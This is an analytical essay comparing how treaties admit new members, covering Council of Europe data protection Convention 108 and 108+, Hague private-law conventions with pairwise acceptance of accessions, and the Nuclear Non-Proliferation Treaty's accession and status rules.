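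Article 23 had the same wording before and after this decision, but the Council had become more willing to use it. There were probably also more possible candidates, since few countries outside Europe had data protection laws in the 1980s. By 2008 many countries had used the convention as a model for new legislation, according to an information sheet from the Council of Europe (2008), so the Council was partly inviting states that had already copied its rules.

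### Uruguay's accession

Uruguay passed its data protection law in August 2008, a month after the ministers' decision, and set up a regulator to enforce it. The regulator started the campaign to join the convention, according to *Uruguay discusses data protection landscape, upcoming conference* (International Association of Privacy Professionals, 2012). Uruguay then asked for an invitation, and the consultative committee gave a favourable opinion on the country's law. On 6 July 2011 the ministers' deputies invited Uruguay to accede to the convention and to its 2001 additional protocol, which requires each party to have an independent supervisory authority.

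On 29 September 2011, the Uruguayan government approved a bill to ratify both texts. In August 2012, while the bill was pending, the European Commission issued an adequacy decision for Uruguay, finding that the country protects personal data well enough for companies in the European Union to send data there without special safeguards. In October, when privacy regulators from around the world met in Punta del Este, the Council of Europe official Jörg Polakiewicz said that Uruguay's accession would be "a key step towards the global promotion" of the treaty (MercoPress, 2012).

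Uruguay deposited its instrument of accession on 10 April 2013. It became the 45th party when the convention took effect for it on 1 August 2013, on the same three-month timetable as the Budapest Convention, according to DataGuidance's *Uruguay accedes to Convention 108* (2013). The process took a little over two years from the invitation, most of it between the government's bill and the deposit.

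Seven more non-European states followed. The dates below come from the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+*, its list of *Relevant Committee of Ministers' Decisions* and the committee opinions on its *Parties* page.

| State | Committee's opinion | Ministers considered the request | Instrument deposited | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2011 | 6 July 2011 | 10 April 2013 | 1 August 2013 |
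| Mauritius | 2014 | 1 April 2015 | 17 June 2016 | 1 October 2016 |
| Senegal | 2015 | 1 July 2015 | 25 August 2016 | 1 December 2016 |
| Tunisia | 2015 | 1–2 December 2015 | 18 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 |
| Cabo Verde | 2016 | 6 July 2016 | 19 June 2018 | 1 October 2018 |
| Mexico | 2017 | by June 2018 | 28 June 2018 | 1 October 2018 |
| Argentina | 2017 | by October 2018 | 25 February 2019 | 1 June 2019 |
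| Morocco | 2012 | 30 January 2013 | May 2019 | 1 September 2019 |

The convention has 55 parties, counting these eight, the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and Russia. Morocco took more than six years to join after the ministers invited it, which they did less than three months before they limited invitations to five years. Burkina Faso received an opinion in 2016 and an invitation by October 2018 but never joined. It also later let its invitation to the Budapest Convention lapse.

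None of the eight states that joined under Article 23 is in Asia. The five African parties all belong to the international organisation of French-speaking countries, as Burkina Faso did when it applied. Contacts among French-speaking governments and regulators may therefore have done as much to bring them in as the accession rules in Article 23.

### What Convention 108+ changes for newcomers

In October 2018 the Council opened for signature a protocol that rewrites most of the convention, and the revised text is known as Convention 108+. It adds genetic and biometric data to the sensitive categories, requires organisations to report serious data breaches, gives people rights over decisions that algorithms make about them, and covers processing for national security, subject to exceptions.

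The 2018 revision also changes the terms of entry. Article 4 of the 1981 text requires a new party to have its national measures in place by the day the convention enters into force for it. The revised article requires those measures to be in force by ratification or accession, which moves the deadline only three or four months earlier. The larger change is that each party must also "secure their effective application" and let a new Convention Committee evaluate whether its measures work. The 1981 text has no such duty, and the earlier committee's test in 2008 concerned only a state's legislation.

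The revised Article 23 requires the Convention Committee to prepare an opinion on a candidate's level of protection before any new accession. This had been the practice since 2008, but the ministers could have dropped it. A state can also ask for an evaluation without applying to join, so it can find out, before committing itself, how much of its law it would have to change.

Under the revised Article 27, the ministers must also obtain the agreement of every party, including those outside the Council of Europe. This gives states like Uruguay a veto they lack under the 1981 text and makes admission harder, although according to the official commentary, the parties seek accession "from all over the world" because data flows across borders (Council of Europe).

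According to the treaty office's note, since the 2018 protocol opened for signature, no state may become a party to the 1981 convention without acceding to the protocol at the same time. Yet Argentina and Morocco joined the convention in 2019 without doing so. Argentina signed the protocol seven months after depositing its instrument of accession and ratified it in 2023. Morocco is not among the signatories listed in Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. Both states had received their invitations before the protocol opened, which may be why the Council of Europe let them join the convention alone.

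### How the committee would judge a candidate

The parties' committee worked on an evaluation method for years before the revised treaty was ready. An earlier version, in the Council of Europe's *Information Elements on the Evaluation and Follow-up Mechanism* (2014), sets out the steps and deadlines:

1. The candidate receives a standard questionnaire and has three months to reply. Observers, non-governmental organisations and independent experts can add comments.
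2. The secretariat has four weeks to ask for missing information.
3. A working group checks the material for up to three months, then writes a draft report within two more. It can propose a field visit if the written answers are not enough.
4. The candidate has two months to comment on the draft, and the full committee then adopts the report at its next meeting or in writing.
5. Within six weeks the committee prepares an opinion for the ministers on whether they can invite the candidate.

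If each step took the full time allowed, the opinion would arrive about fourteen months after the questionnaire went out, and the ministers would not yet have begun their own procedure. A candidate that receives a negative opinion is offered legal advice or a cooperation project, and can presumably try again.

The reviewers examine the national law in force, the supervisory authority's independence, powers and budget, the remedies open to individuals, and the case law. They must also look at other laws that weaken data protection, such as those giving powers to the police or intelligence services, and ask whether each exception is necessary and proportionate. If a small regulator has published few decisions, the reviewers may have little evidence of how the law works in practice.

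Cécile de Terwangne, a Belgian law professor, updated the method to fit the final text of the revision, and the parties' committee endorsed it in November 2021. *Evaluation and review mechanism under Convention 108+* (de Terwangne 2021) describes review groups of six experts, each with a substitute. The experts would serve as individuals for three years and step aside when the group examines their own country. The replies and the draft report would stay confidential, but the report that the committee adopts would be public. No candidate would have to hand over classified information, which limits what the groups can learn about surveillance. Existing parties would go through the same review in turn, every six years according to the slides in de Terwangne's *Convention 108+ evaluation*. The 2014 version of the method had proposed every ten years.

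Campaigners wanted a larger role in evaluation and follow-up under the convention. In August 2019 the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf made a submission to the committee on behalf of the Australian Privacy Foundation, with comments from a privacy group in Washington. He published it as *NGO involvement in the evaluation and follow-up mechanisms for data protection Convention*. Outside groups often know whether a regulator is active, and a candidate government has an incentive to describe its own regulator favourably.

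The committee would adopt its opinion by a four-fifths majority. If the revision takes effect among only some of the parties, the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* requires at least 34 of them to be present for a meeting to count. With 38 parties, five absences would prevent an opinion. Even a favourable opinion does not guarantee an invitation, because the ministers only have to decide in light of it and any one party can still refuse.

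### The wait for 38 ratifications

The 2018 protocol is not in force. The original convention needed five ratifications and got them in less than five years. The protocol was to enter into force once every party to the convention had ratified it or, from 11 October 2023, once 38 had. The first condition let any one of more than fifty states block the revision, and the second removed that veto after five years.

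When the fallback became available, 28 states had ratified. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). The treaty office's *Recent Changes for Treaties* lists for autumn 2026, up to 9 November, record no others. More than eight years after it opened for signature, the protocol still needs four more ratifications to enter into force under the fallback.

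Ratification has also slowed. Two states ratified in 2019, eight in 2020, five in 2021, five in 2022 and eleven in 2023. No state ratified in 2024, and only Greece, Monaco and Moldova have done so since. Twelve states have signed without ratifying, among them the United Kingdom, Norway and Russia, whose signature the Council treats as suspended. Nine parties have not signed: Azerbaijan, Denmark, Georgia, Mexico, Montenegro, Morocco, Senegal, Turkey and Ukraine.

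Eight members of the European Union have yet to ratify (Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden), and any four of them could bring the revision into force, so outsiders are not the main cause of the delay. These eight states already apply EU rules that are stricter than the protocol, so ratifying would change little for their citizens, which is probably why their parliaments have not hurried. In March 2026 the European Commission told the committee's bureau that it would support EU members in ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108* (2026).

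Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they apply the 2018 protocol provisionally, although Norway has not ratified it. No state has joined Convention 108 since Morocco in September 2019, whereas the Budapest Convention, which has a similar invitation procedure, gained Seychelles and Kazakhstan in September and October 2026. A government that wants to join Convention 108 must accept the revised treaty, which is not yet in force. Since April 2022, new parties from outside the Council of Europe have also had to help pay for monitoring.

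Some states outside the convention are still interested in it. At the bureau's March 2026 meeting, Ecuador reported that it had committed to accede, and Brazil reported that a pre-evaluation of its law had begun. In June the full committee made Kazakhstan an observer, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026).

### Does EU law push states to join?

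Many governments outside Europe would value a data protection treaty most for free movement of personal data from the European Union, which Convention 108+ does not fully provide. Article 14 bars a party from blocking transfers to another party solely to protect personal data (reprinted in the Dutch official journal, Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Protocol tot wijziging van het Verdrag tot bescherming van personen*, 2018). But it exempts parties bound by "harmonised rules of protection" within a regional organisation. EU members are bound by such rules, so a French company may still need special safeguards to send customer records to Senegal, although both countries are parties to the 1981 convention.

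Accession to Convention 108 has a limited role in EU law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the European Commission decides which countries provide adequate protection for personal data. Under Recital 105, the Commission should take account of a country's accession to the convention and its additional protocol. But a recital explains a law without creating an obligation of its own, and the Commission also weighs the rule of law, limits on state surveillance and the independence of the country's data protection regulator.

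In its 2012 decision on Uruguay, made under an older EU law, the European Commission cited the Council of Europe's invitation to accede and the committee's favourable opinion as points in the country's favour. But Uruguay had not yet acceded, so the decision cannot have depended on membership.

The wider record also suggests that the incentive is weak. Argentina, the only other non-European party with an EU adequacy decision, received it in 2003, sixteen years before it acceded. Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia joined the convention and have no such decision. Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea have one but have never joined. Japan received its decision in January 2019, after adopting stricter supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU. South Korea received one in December 2021, after a reform that strengthened its independent data protection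 commission.

Accession has therefore been neither necessary nor sufficient for free data flows from the EU. Japan and South Korea traded enough with Europe to make direct negotiation worthwhile for both sides, and they changed their rules on the points the Commission cared about. A smaller economy may struggle to get the Commission's attention. For Mauritius or Senegal, the convention offered outside recognition of their laws, a seat on the committee, and perhaps a better position if the Commission ever opened talks. Those benefits could have been reason enough to join, but they are much smaller than those of an adequacy decision.

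### Can the treaty become global?

Most countries with data protection laws have neither joined the convention nor obtained an EU decision. Greenleaf, who has counted these laws for more than a decade, listed 132 countries with one in early 2019, 145 in early 2021 and 162 in early 2023. His figures include some territories with their own laws, such as Hong Kong, which could not accede by themselves, and they count laws whether or not anybody enforces them. Over the same four years, the number of parties to Convention 108, which promotes such laws, rose from 53 to 55, so the parties fell from about 40 per cent of Greenleaf's total to about a third.

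Many of the newer data protection laws borrow more from the EU's rules than from the convention. A legislature can copy the EU's rules without asking anyone, and businesses that trade with Europe often have to follow them anyway. In 2018 the Polish regulator noted that many non-parties had used Convention 108 as a model and attended its committee as observers, and that nearly 70 countries in all took part in the committee (UODO's *Opening for signature of the Protocol amending the Convention 108*). Some of those observers may prefer to have access to the discussions without taking on the obligations.

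Greenleaf has nonetheless argued that Convention 108 is the only realistic basis for a global data privacy treaty. It already binds its parties, it admits states from any region, and many laws outside Europe come close to its standard. A new UN treaty would take years to negotiate, and governments with little interest in privacy would help write it. The UN cybercrime treaty gives some support to the point about delay, since it is still not in force nearly seven years after the General Assembly voted to start negotiations. Greenleaf's argument depends on the parties maintaining the standard for admission, because admitting states with weak laws would make the treaty less useful to existing parties.

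Critics of the expansion say that the parties admitted some states whose laws looked adequate on paper but had little effect. The public record gives them some support. Of the nine candidates on which the committee published an opinion, eight joined and the ninth was invited but did not join. Argentina and Morocco joined without accepting the revised treaty. However, requests that failed early may not appear in that record, and the success rate would also be high if governments applied only once their laws were ready.

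The criticism applies at least as much to the Council's own members, which joined by ratifying and needed no invitation. Azerbaijan became a party in 2010 and Russia in 2013, and Turkey ratified in 2016, 35 years after it signed. The committee's 2014 method would also have required an evaluation of member states before they ratified, but by then all of them except Turkey and San Marino were already parties. The secretariat now proposes to evaluate the laws of all 38 states that have ratified the revision as soon as it enters into force. This review would not cover Azerbaijan, Mexico, Morocco, Russia, Senegal or Turkey unless they join the revised treaty.

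## Hague conventions on private law

Several treaties of the Hague Conference on Private International Law let each party decide whether the treaty applies between itself and a new member. A treaty may therefore apply between a new member and France but not between the same member and Germany. This is pairwise accession, which specialists also call bilateralisation. A party that distrusts a new member can refuse to apply the treaty with it but cannot stop it from joining. Under the Budapest Convention and Convention 108, the parties decide together whether to admit an outsider, and the decision holds for all of them.

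The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is an intergovernmental organisation based in the Netherlands. It is more than 130 years old and has over 90 members, including the European Union, according to an HCCH (2024) guide to its treaties on children. It deals with private disputes and paperwork that cross borders, and its treaties offer what HCCH's *Annual Report 2025* calls "internationally agreed solutions" to questions such as how one country recognises and enforces another's decisions.

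Five of these treaties show the range of problems covered and of accession clauses. The Apostille Convention of 1961 concerns public documents such as birth certificates and diplomas. Authorities abroad often want proof that such a document is genuine, and without a treaty the holder may have to take it through several authorities and then the destination country's consulate. Under the convention, a single certificate from an authority in the country of origin, called an apostille, replaces these steps. It confirms the signature and the seal but not the content. The Service Convention of 1965 covers the delivery of court papers to defendants abroad. The Judgments Convention of 2019 requires courts to recognise and enforce many civil judgments from other countries that have joined.

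If one parent wrongfully takes a child abroad or keeps the child there, the Hague Child Abduction Convention of 1980 lets the other parent ask for the child's prompt return, so that the courts at home can decide on custody. Each member country appoints a central authority to handle these requests. The Hague Adoption Convention of 1993 sets safeguards for international adoptions and makes the authorities in both countries share responsibility for them.

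### Five accession clauses

Under all five treaties, an outside state can deposit an instrument of accession without an invitation. The clauses differ mainly in what happens if an existing party objects or does nothing.

| Convention and clause | Who joins under the clause | If an existing party does nothing | If an existing party objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostille (1961), Article 12 | States that could not sign | The treaty applies between the two after the six-month period for objections and a further 60 days | The treaty does not apply between the two |
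| Service (1965), Article 28 | States not represented at the Conference's 1964 session | The treaty enters into force for the newcomer after the six-month period | One objection from a state that has ratified keeps the newcomer out altogether |
| Child Abduction (1980), Article 38 | States that were not members of the Conference in 1980 | The treaty does not apply between the two | No objection is necessary |
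| Adoption (1993), Article 44 | States that could not sign | The treaty applies between the two after the six-month period | The treaty does not apply between the two |
| Judgments (2019), Article 29 | Every state, whether it ratifies or accedes | The treaty applies between the two after twelve months | The treaty does not apply between the two |

The Service Convention is the exception, because an objection blocks the newcomer's accession entirely, instead of only blocking treaty relations with the objecting state. This is closer to the Budapest rule of unanimous consent, although silence counts as agreement and states that joined by accession have no veto.

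The Child Abduction Convention has the most demanding accession clause of the four conventions under which accession takes effect pair by pair. An accession has effect only between the acceding state and those parties that "will have declared their acceptance", which *A milestone for the Child Abduction Convention* (Celis, 2019) describes as a bilateralisation regime. There is no deadline for acceptance, so a party that never decides has in practice refused. Under the Apostille and Adoption conventions, a party that takes no action enters into treaty relations with the acceding state.

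Under the older treaties, a state that could sign at the start becomes a partner of all the other original states when it ratifies, even if they object by then. Article 29 of the Judgments Convention instead lets a state refuse relations with any other party, including one that ratifies. The state can do this when it joins the convention itself or within twelve months of learning that the other party has joined. It can withdraw a refusal later but cannot make one after the period ends.

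These differences have had no obvious effect on the number of parties. In September 2022 the Child Abduction Convention had 101 parties, the Adoption Convention 104 and the Service Convention 79 (HCCH 2022), although a newcomer to the Child Abduction Convention needs declarations of acceptance and a newcomer to the Adoption Convention does not. By July 2026 the Child Abduction Convention had 103 parties and the Apostille Convention 130, according to the HCCH status tables. A government deciding whether to accede may care more about a convention's subject than its accession clause. It becomes a party under either clause, but the clause affects how many of the other parties it can then deal with under the convention.

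### How many relationships one treaty contains

A treaty with pairwise accession is a set of two-state relationships under one text. If it has n parties, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, since each party can be paired with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. The 103 parties to the Child Abduction Convention make 103 × 102 / 2 = 5,253 possible pairs, and the next state to accede would add another 103.

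By comparison, the Budapest Convention's 82 parties form 3,321 pairs, and that treaty applies within all of them.

According to the HCCH's table, 70 of the 103 parties to the Child Abduction Convention joined by accession. Most of the other 33 ratified it. The exceptions are China, for which the convention covers only Hong Kong and Macao, and five successor states of Yugoslavia. These 33 states form 528 pairs that need no declaration of acceptance. The remaining 4,725 pairs, 90 per cent of the total, include at least one acceding state, so one state must accept the other's accession. If both states acceded, a single declaration can be enough, because the state that joined earlier accepts the one that joined later.

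States that were members of the Conference in 1980 could ratify, while others had to accede, but that membership is a poor guide to whether a state's courts will return a child. Every earlier party had to decide whether to accept New Zealand, South Korea and Singapore, which acceded, but the original states had no such choice about Venezuela and Turkey, which ratified.

The number of pairs in force is between 528 and 5,253. The HCCH's *Spreadsheet showing acceptances of accessions to the Child Abduction Convention* lists them state by state, without dates. The Netherlands, which ratified in 1990, has the convention in force with about 95 countries, close to the maximum of 102. States that acceded can have far fewer partners, as in Morocco's case, described below.

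Even a full count would exaggerate the practical gaps. Nigel Lowe and Victoria Stephens estimated that there were about 2,720 applications under the convention in 2021, when its 101 parties formed 5,050 pairs (Lowe and Stephens (2024), in *Global Report*). Even if no pair had more than one case, nearly half would have had none. It matters little if the convention is not in force between, say, Fiji and Turkmenistan. Missing relations matter where families move between the two countries, but application statistics are little help in finding those gaps, because a parent cannot use the convention between two states that have no relations under it.

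### China and the Apostille Convention

China deposited its instrument of accession to the Apostille Convention on 8 March 2023. The other parties then had six months to object. Only India did, on 8 September, the last day of the period, in a one-sentence notice that gave no reason. The convention entered into force for China on 7 November, 60 days after the deadline.

Chinese exporters, students and families can now use an apostille in most of the countries where they need one, but documents sent between China and India still need legalisation. If accession had required unanimous consent, India's one-sentence objection would have kept China out of the treaty.

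Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain objected when India itself acceded in 2004. Four of them withdrew their objections between January 2008 and October 2009, but the HCCH's table shows no withdrawal by Germany. Portugal also tried to object, but its notice reached the depositary ten days late and had no legal effect, so the convention applied between Portugal and India. Under the Child Abduction Convention, a missed deadline would have had the opposite result.

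Most accessions to the Apostille Convention meet no objections. The HCCH's table flags 21 of the 88 parties that joined by accession as having met objections. Two others, Albania and Georgia, met objections that the objecting states have all withdrawn. A few newcomers have had a harder time than China. Twelve states, eleven of them members of the European Union, objected to Bangladesh's accession in 2024 and 2025. Austria, Germany and Greece objected to Algeria's in 2026.

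States seldom explain their objections, but Hungary did in December 2004, when it objected to Azerbaijan's accession because Azerbaijan had not designated the authorities that would issue apostilles. Azerbaijan named them, and Hungary withdrew its objection ten weeks later. An objection with a stated reason gives the acceding state a specific problem to fix. Germany had objected to Azerbaijan's accession a few days before Hungary and did not withdraw its objection until March 2026, more than 21 years later. Article 12 does not require states to review old objections, and the last of the five objections to Albania's accession was not withdrawn until 2018.

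### Morocco and the Child Abduction Convention

Morocco acceded to the Child Abduction Convention on 9 March 2010. Israel accepted the accession eight days later, the Netherlands a week after that and France on 1 April. By the end of the year, 15 states had accepted it, including Germany and Sweden. Spain and Belgium followed in 2011. Like France and the Netherlands, both have large Moroccan communities.

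Acceptances then slowed. The United States accepted in September 2012, Britain in April 2016, Canada in April 2017 and Brazil two months later. The latest acceptance on the HCCH list for Morocco is Bosnia and Herzegovina's, in June 2023. By then 56 of the 82 states that could accept had done so. Those 82 were Japan and the 81 states that were parties before Morocco. Japan ratified in 2014, had to accept earlier accessions one by one, and accepted Morocco's on the day it ratified. The 26 states that had not accepted included Australia and Turkey.

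Distrust probably explains some of this. A government that accepts an accession commits its courts to sending children back to the other country, and it may first want to see whether that country's judges and central authority will do the same. The Child Abduction Convention has no procedure for withdrawing an acceptance, which is another reason for caution.

But much of the delay looks like neglect. Monaco, a party since 1992, accepted Morocco on 25 January 2021 in a notice covering 18 accessions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the civil aspects of international child abduction*, which lists the depositary's notices, shows that Colombia accepted 17 accessions in May 2020 and Georgia accepted 11 in June 2026. It seems unlikely that these governments spent years weighing each candidate and happened to decide on all of them together. In October 2026 South Korea accepted the Philippines,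 which had acceded ten years earlier.

States that had acceded were less likely to accept Morocco's accession. Of the 49 that had acceded before Morocco, 28 accepted (57 per cent), compared with 28 of the 33 parties that joined by other means (85 per cent). If all 70 acceding states had been accepted at the same rates as Morocco, the convention would be in force between about 3,900 of the 5,253 possible pairs of parties, or roughly three-quarters. This extrapolates from one country with unusually close ties to Europe, so the true share could easily be lower.

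### Opinion 1/13

Until 2014 each member of the European Union decided for itself whether to accept an accession to the Child Abduction Convention. Nineteen of the 28 members accepted Morocco's accession between March 2010 and April 2013. The European Commission believed that this power belonged to the Union. In 2011 it proposed a decision under which the members would accept Morocco's accession together, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, did not adopt the proposal at the time, and the Commission asked the EU's Court of Justice for an opinion.

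In Opinion 1/13 of 14 October 2014, the Court concluded that the Union's exclusive competence covers "the acceptance of the accession of a non-Union country" to the convention (quoted from the text on BAILII, a free database of court decisions). Exclusive competence means that members may act only if the Union authorises them.

The Court based its reasoning on Brussels IIa, an EU regulation that builds on the Hague convention and has its own rules for abductions between members. A case might involve two members and a country outside the Union whose accession only one of them has accepted. The Court thought that separate decisions on acceptance could undermine the uniform application of the regulation. The convention leaves a gap between two states for those states to resolve, but within the Union it had become a problem for the other members too.

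According to Beaumont, in *A Critical Analysis of the Judicial Activism of the Court of Justice*, only Italy's government shared the Court's view, while France, Greece and Poland argued that the Union had no external competence in the matter. The title indicates that Beaumont disapproves of the ruling.

Recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/2313* (2016) explain that the Union can neither accede to the convention nor deposit a declaration of acceptance, because only states can be parties. Instead, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Parliament gives its view, and the Council authorises the members to deposit their own declarations. The Council must act unanimously because this is family law. Denmark takes no part in EU measures of this kind and still decides alone. The convention's rule was designed to let each party judge a newcomer separately,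 but for the other 26 members it now works much like the unanimous consent of the Budapest Convention, because an acceding state is accepted by all of them or by none.

The first joint acceptances concerned Andorra and Singapore, whose accessions some EU members had already accepted individually (Conflict of Laws' *All Member States of the European Union to accept the accession*). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/2357* (2015), on Morocco, left existing acceptances in place. No member had accepted Morocco's accession since April 2013, and the remaining nine, including Denmark, did so between April 2016 and June 2017.

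Later applicants could not collect early acceptances from the more willing members, and they waited longer:

- The Philippines acceded in March 2016, but the Commission's proposal to accept it dates only from 2021, on the record kept by Parltrack.
- Pakistan acceded in December 2016. In December 2024 the EU procedure was still awaiting a final decision, according to Parltrack, and the depositary's notices from then until mid-October 2026 show no EU member accepting it. The United States had accepted it in July 2020.
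- Cabo Verde acceded in October 2022. Switzerland accepted in September 2023. Greece, the Netherlands, Germany, Luxembourg and Lithuania did so between August and October 2026.

Some of these delays would have happened anyway. Members may have had doubts about Pakistan that had nothing to do with the procedure, and Austria and Poland had left Morocco waiting for years when they were free to act. The joint procedure eventually brought acceptances from members that had shown no sign of giving them. But the change probably hurt acceding countries. Morocco had ten EU partners within six months of acceding, including the countries where it most needed the treaty. Cabo Verde, which has many emigrants in Portugal and the Netherlands, waited almost four years for the Dutch acceptance.

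### What the design gains and where it fails

Pairwise accession lets a country join a convention before every party trusts it. China joined the Apostille Convention without India's agreement, and Morocco and France could start returning children to each other while two dozen other governments did nothing. The same rule helps avoid disputes over who counts as a state. Kosovo, which is not a member of the United Nations, has been a party to the Apostille Convention since July 2016. Some governments objected to its accession, but those that do not recognise it could decline treaty relations with it without fighting over its admission.

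The arrangement also lets a treaty take effect before all its parties have settled their doubts. Four of the five states that objected to India's accession withdrew their objections within five years, and meanwhile the convention was in force between India and every other party. If accession had required unanimous consent, the objecting states could not have watched India's apostilles in use elsewhere, and India would have had less reason to set up the system.

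The drawback is that treaty relations are missing where trust is lowest, which is often where people need the rules most. A parent in Germany whose child the other parent has taken to Pakistan is worse off than one whose child has been taken to Switzerland, because Germany has not accepted Pakistan's accession. Germany may have good reason to hesitate, since a treaty relationship does little if the other country's courts do not honour it. But refusing the relationship does nothing to protect the child, and the parent must rely on Pakistani law and diplomacy, as before the accession.

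A count of parties shows none of this. Lowe and Stephens note that the convention is not operational in Gabon, Guyana and Iraq, though the status table lists each as a full party. It lists no central authority for Gabon or Iraq. Acceptance does not guarantee results either. In 2021 only 39 per cent of return applications ended in the child's return, compared with 51 per cent in 2003, and applications took an average of 207 days. The HCCH takes a more favourable view. According to its 2023 annual report, delegates at a meeting that October concluded that the convention was in general "operating effectively".

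Drafters can avoid some of the gaps by letting an accession take effect with every existing party that does not object by a deadline. Tunisia acceded to the Apostille and Child Abduction conventions on the same day, 10 July 2017. By the end of March 2018 the Apostille Convention applied between Tunisia and every party that had not objected in time. The Child Abduction Convention applies only between Tunisia and the parties that accept its accession, and Cyprus's acceptance did not reach the depositary until December 2023. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the clause, because the two treaties require very different degrees of trust, since a false diploma does less harm than the loss of a child. Still, an opt-out rule with a deadline leaves gaps only where a government objects, whereas an opt-in rule also leaves them where a government has not considered the accession. The Conference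 returned to the opt-out rule in the Adoption Convention and kept it in the Judgments Convention, with a longer period for objections.

A weakness of an opt-out rule is that governments have to judge a newcomer within six or twelve months, when they may know little about how it will apply the treaty. If the newcomer's courts deteriorate later, governments cannot object and can only leave the treaty, which would also end their relations under it with all the other parties.

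The design also depends on the kind of duty the treaty creates. When France must return a child to Morocco, it owes that duty to Morocco. Morocco loses nothing if France has no such relationship with some third state, and a state can perform its duties towards one partner without performing them towards another. A promise not to test nuclear weapons cannot be divided in this way, because a state that refrains from testing does so towards everyone. A party that declined relations with that state would still benefit from its restraint, and could not in practice drop its own promise towards that state while keeping it towards the rest.

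Opinion 1/13 shows that even duties that look bilateral can affect other states when the states concerned share a second set of rules or people can move easily between them. This objection to pairwise accession would be much stronger for a treaty meant to prevent a harm that crosses borders by itself, as a treaty on frontier AI would be. Pairwise accession could suit the parts that involve an exchange between two governments, such as sharing evidence or recognising each other's certificates, but each party would have to make the central promises to all the others.

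## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Any state can join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without an invitation, a review of its laws or the consent of existing parties, but it cannot choose its status under the treaty. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, 18 months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty does not require them to disarm by any set date, while all other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

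The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). They are every UN member except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, plus the Holy See and Palestine. The total includes North Korea, which says it has left.

### Free accession, fixed status

Article IX contains both the accession rule and the definition of a nuclear-weapon state. A state that did not sign before the treaty entered into force "may accede to it at any time" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It deposits its instrument of accession in London, Moscow or Washington, and the treaty binds it from that day, without the waiting period of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

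The same article defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The cutoff date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could gain the status by testing a bomb before the deadline. The treaty also gives no committee the power to grant it.

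Changing the date would require an amendment, which Article VIII makes nearly impossible. A majority of all parties must approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The same states must then ratify the amendment before it enters into force, and even then it binds only the parties that ratify it.

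Entry into force also depended on which states joined. The treaty needed ratification by the three depositary governments (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States) and by forty other signatories, which it had by 5 March 1970. It did not require ratification by France or China. If it had required all five nuclear-weapon states to ratify, it could not have entered into force until 1992.

### Safeguards after accession

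Nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass weapons on or help others make them, and non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or seek them. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI requires them all to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Article III also requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Each agreement must cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, so that inspectors can check that none goes into weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state that accedes must begin negotiating its agreement by the day it deposits its instrument of accession, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

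The treaty's safeguards checks come after a state accedes, when it already has a member's rights, whereas Convention 108 reviews candidates before they join. If a state delays its safeguards agreement, the other parties can complain but cannot revoke its membership. A few small states with little nuclear material went decades without an agreement, which did little harm, but North Korea's delay mattered much more.

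### Who joined, and when

In June 1968 the UN General Assembly voted on the finished text. The IAEA's record of the vote lists four states against (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil, France, India, Saudi Arabia and Spain. All of those 25 states except India have since joined. Pakistan and Israel neither opposed the text nor abstained, but they have not joined. A state's vote in 1968 was therefore a poor guide to whether it would join.

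Most of the early members had no weapons programme and little prospect of one, so they gave up an option they were unlikely to use, and in return their neighbours gave it up too. The choice was harder for industrial states that could have built a bomb. West Germany signed in 1969 but ratified only in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976. Both worried about inspections of their nuclear industries and about committing themselves permanently, although American protection made the commitment easier. The negotiators had limited the treaty's first term to 25 years partly to reassure states like these. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

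| State | First nuclear test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 1945, 1949, 1952 | Ratified between 1968 and 1970 as nuclear-weapon states |
| France, China | 1960, 1964 | Acceded in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states |
| South Africa | None confirmed | Acceded in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | None of their own | Acceded in 1993 and 1994, with Soviet weapons still on their soil |
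| India, Pakistan | 1974, 1998 | Never joined |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Acceded in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

France and China could have joined as nuclear-weapon states at any time after 1968. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party, and China denounced the treaty for years as a tool of the superpowers. Both announced in 1991 that they would accede, as the Cold War ended and after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's secret weapons programme. The terms had not changed since 1968, so only a change in what these governments wanted can explain the timing.

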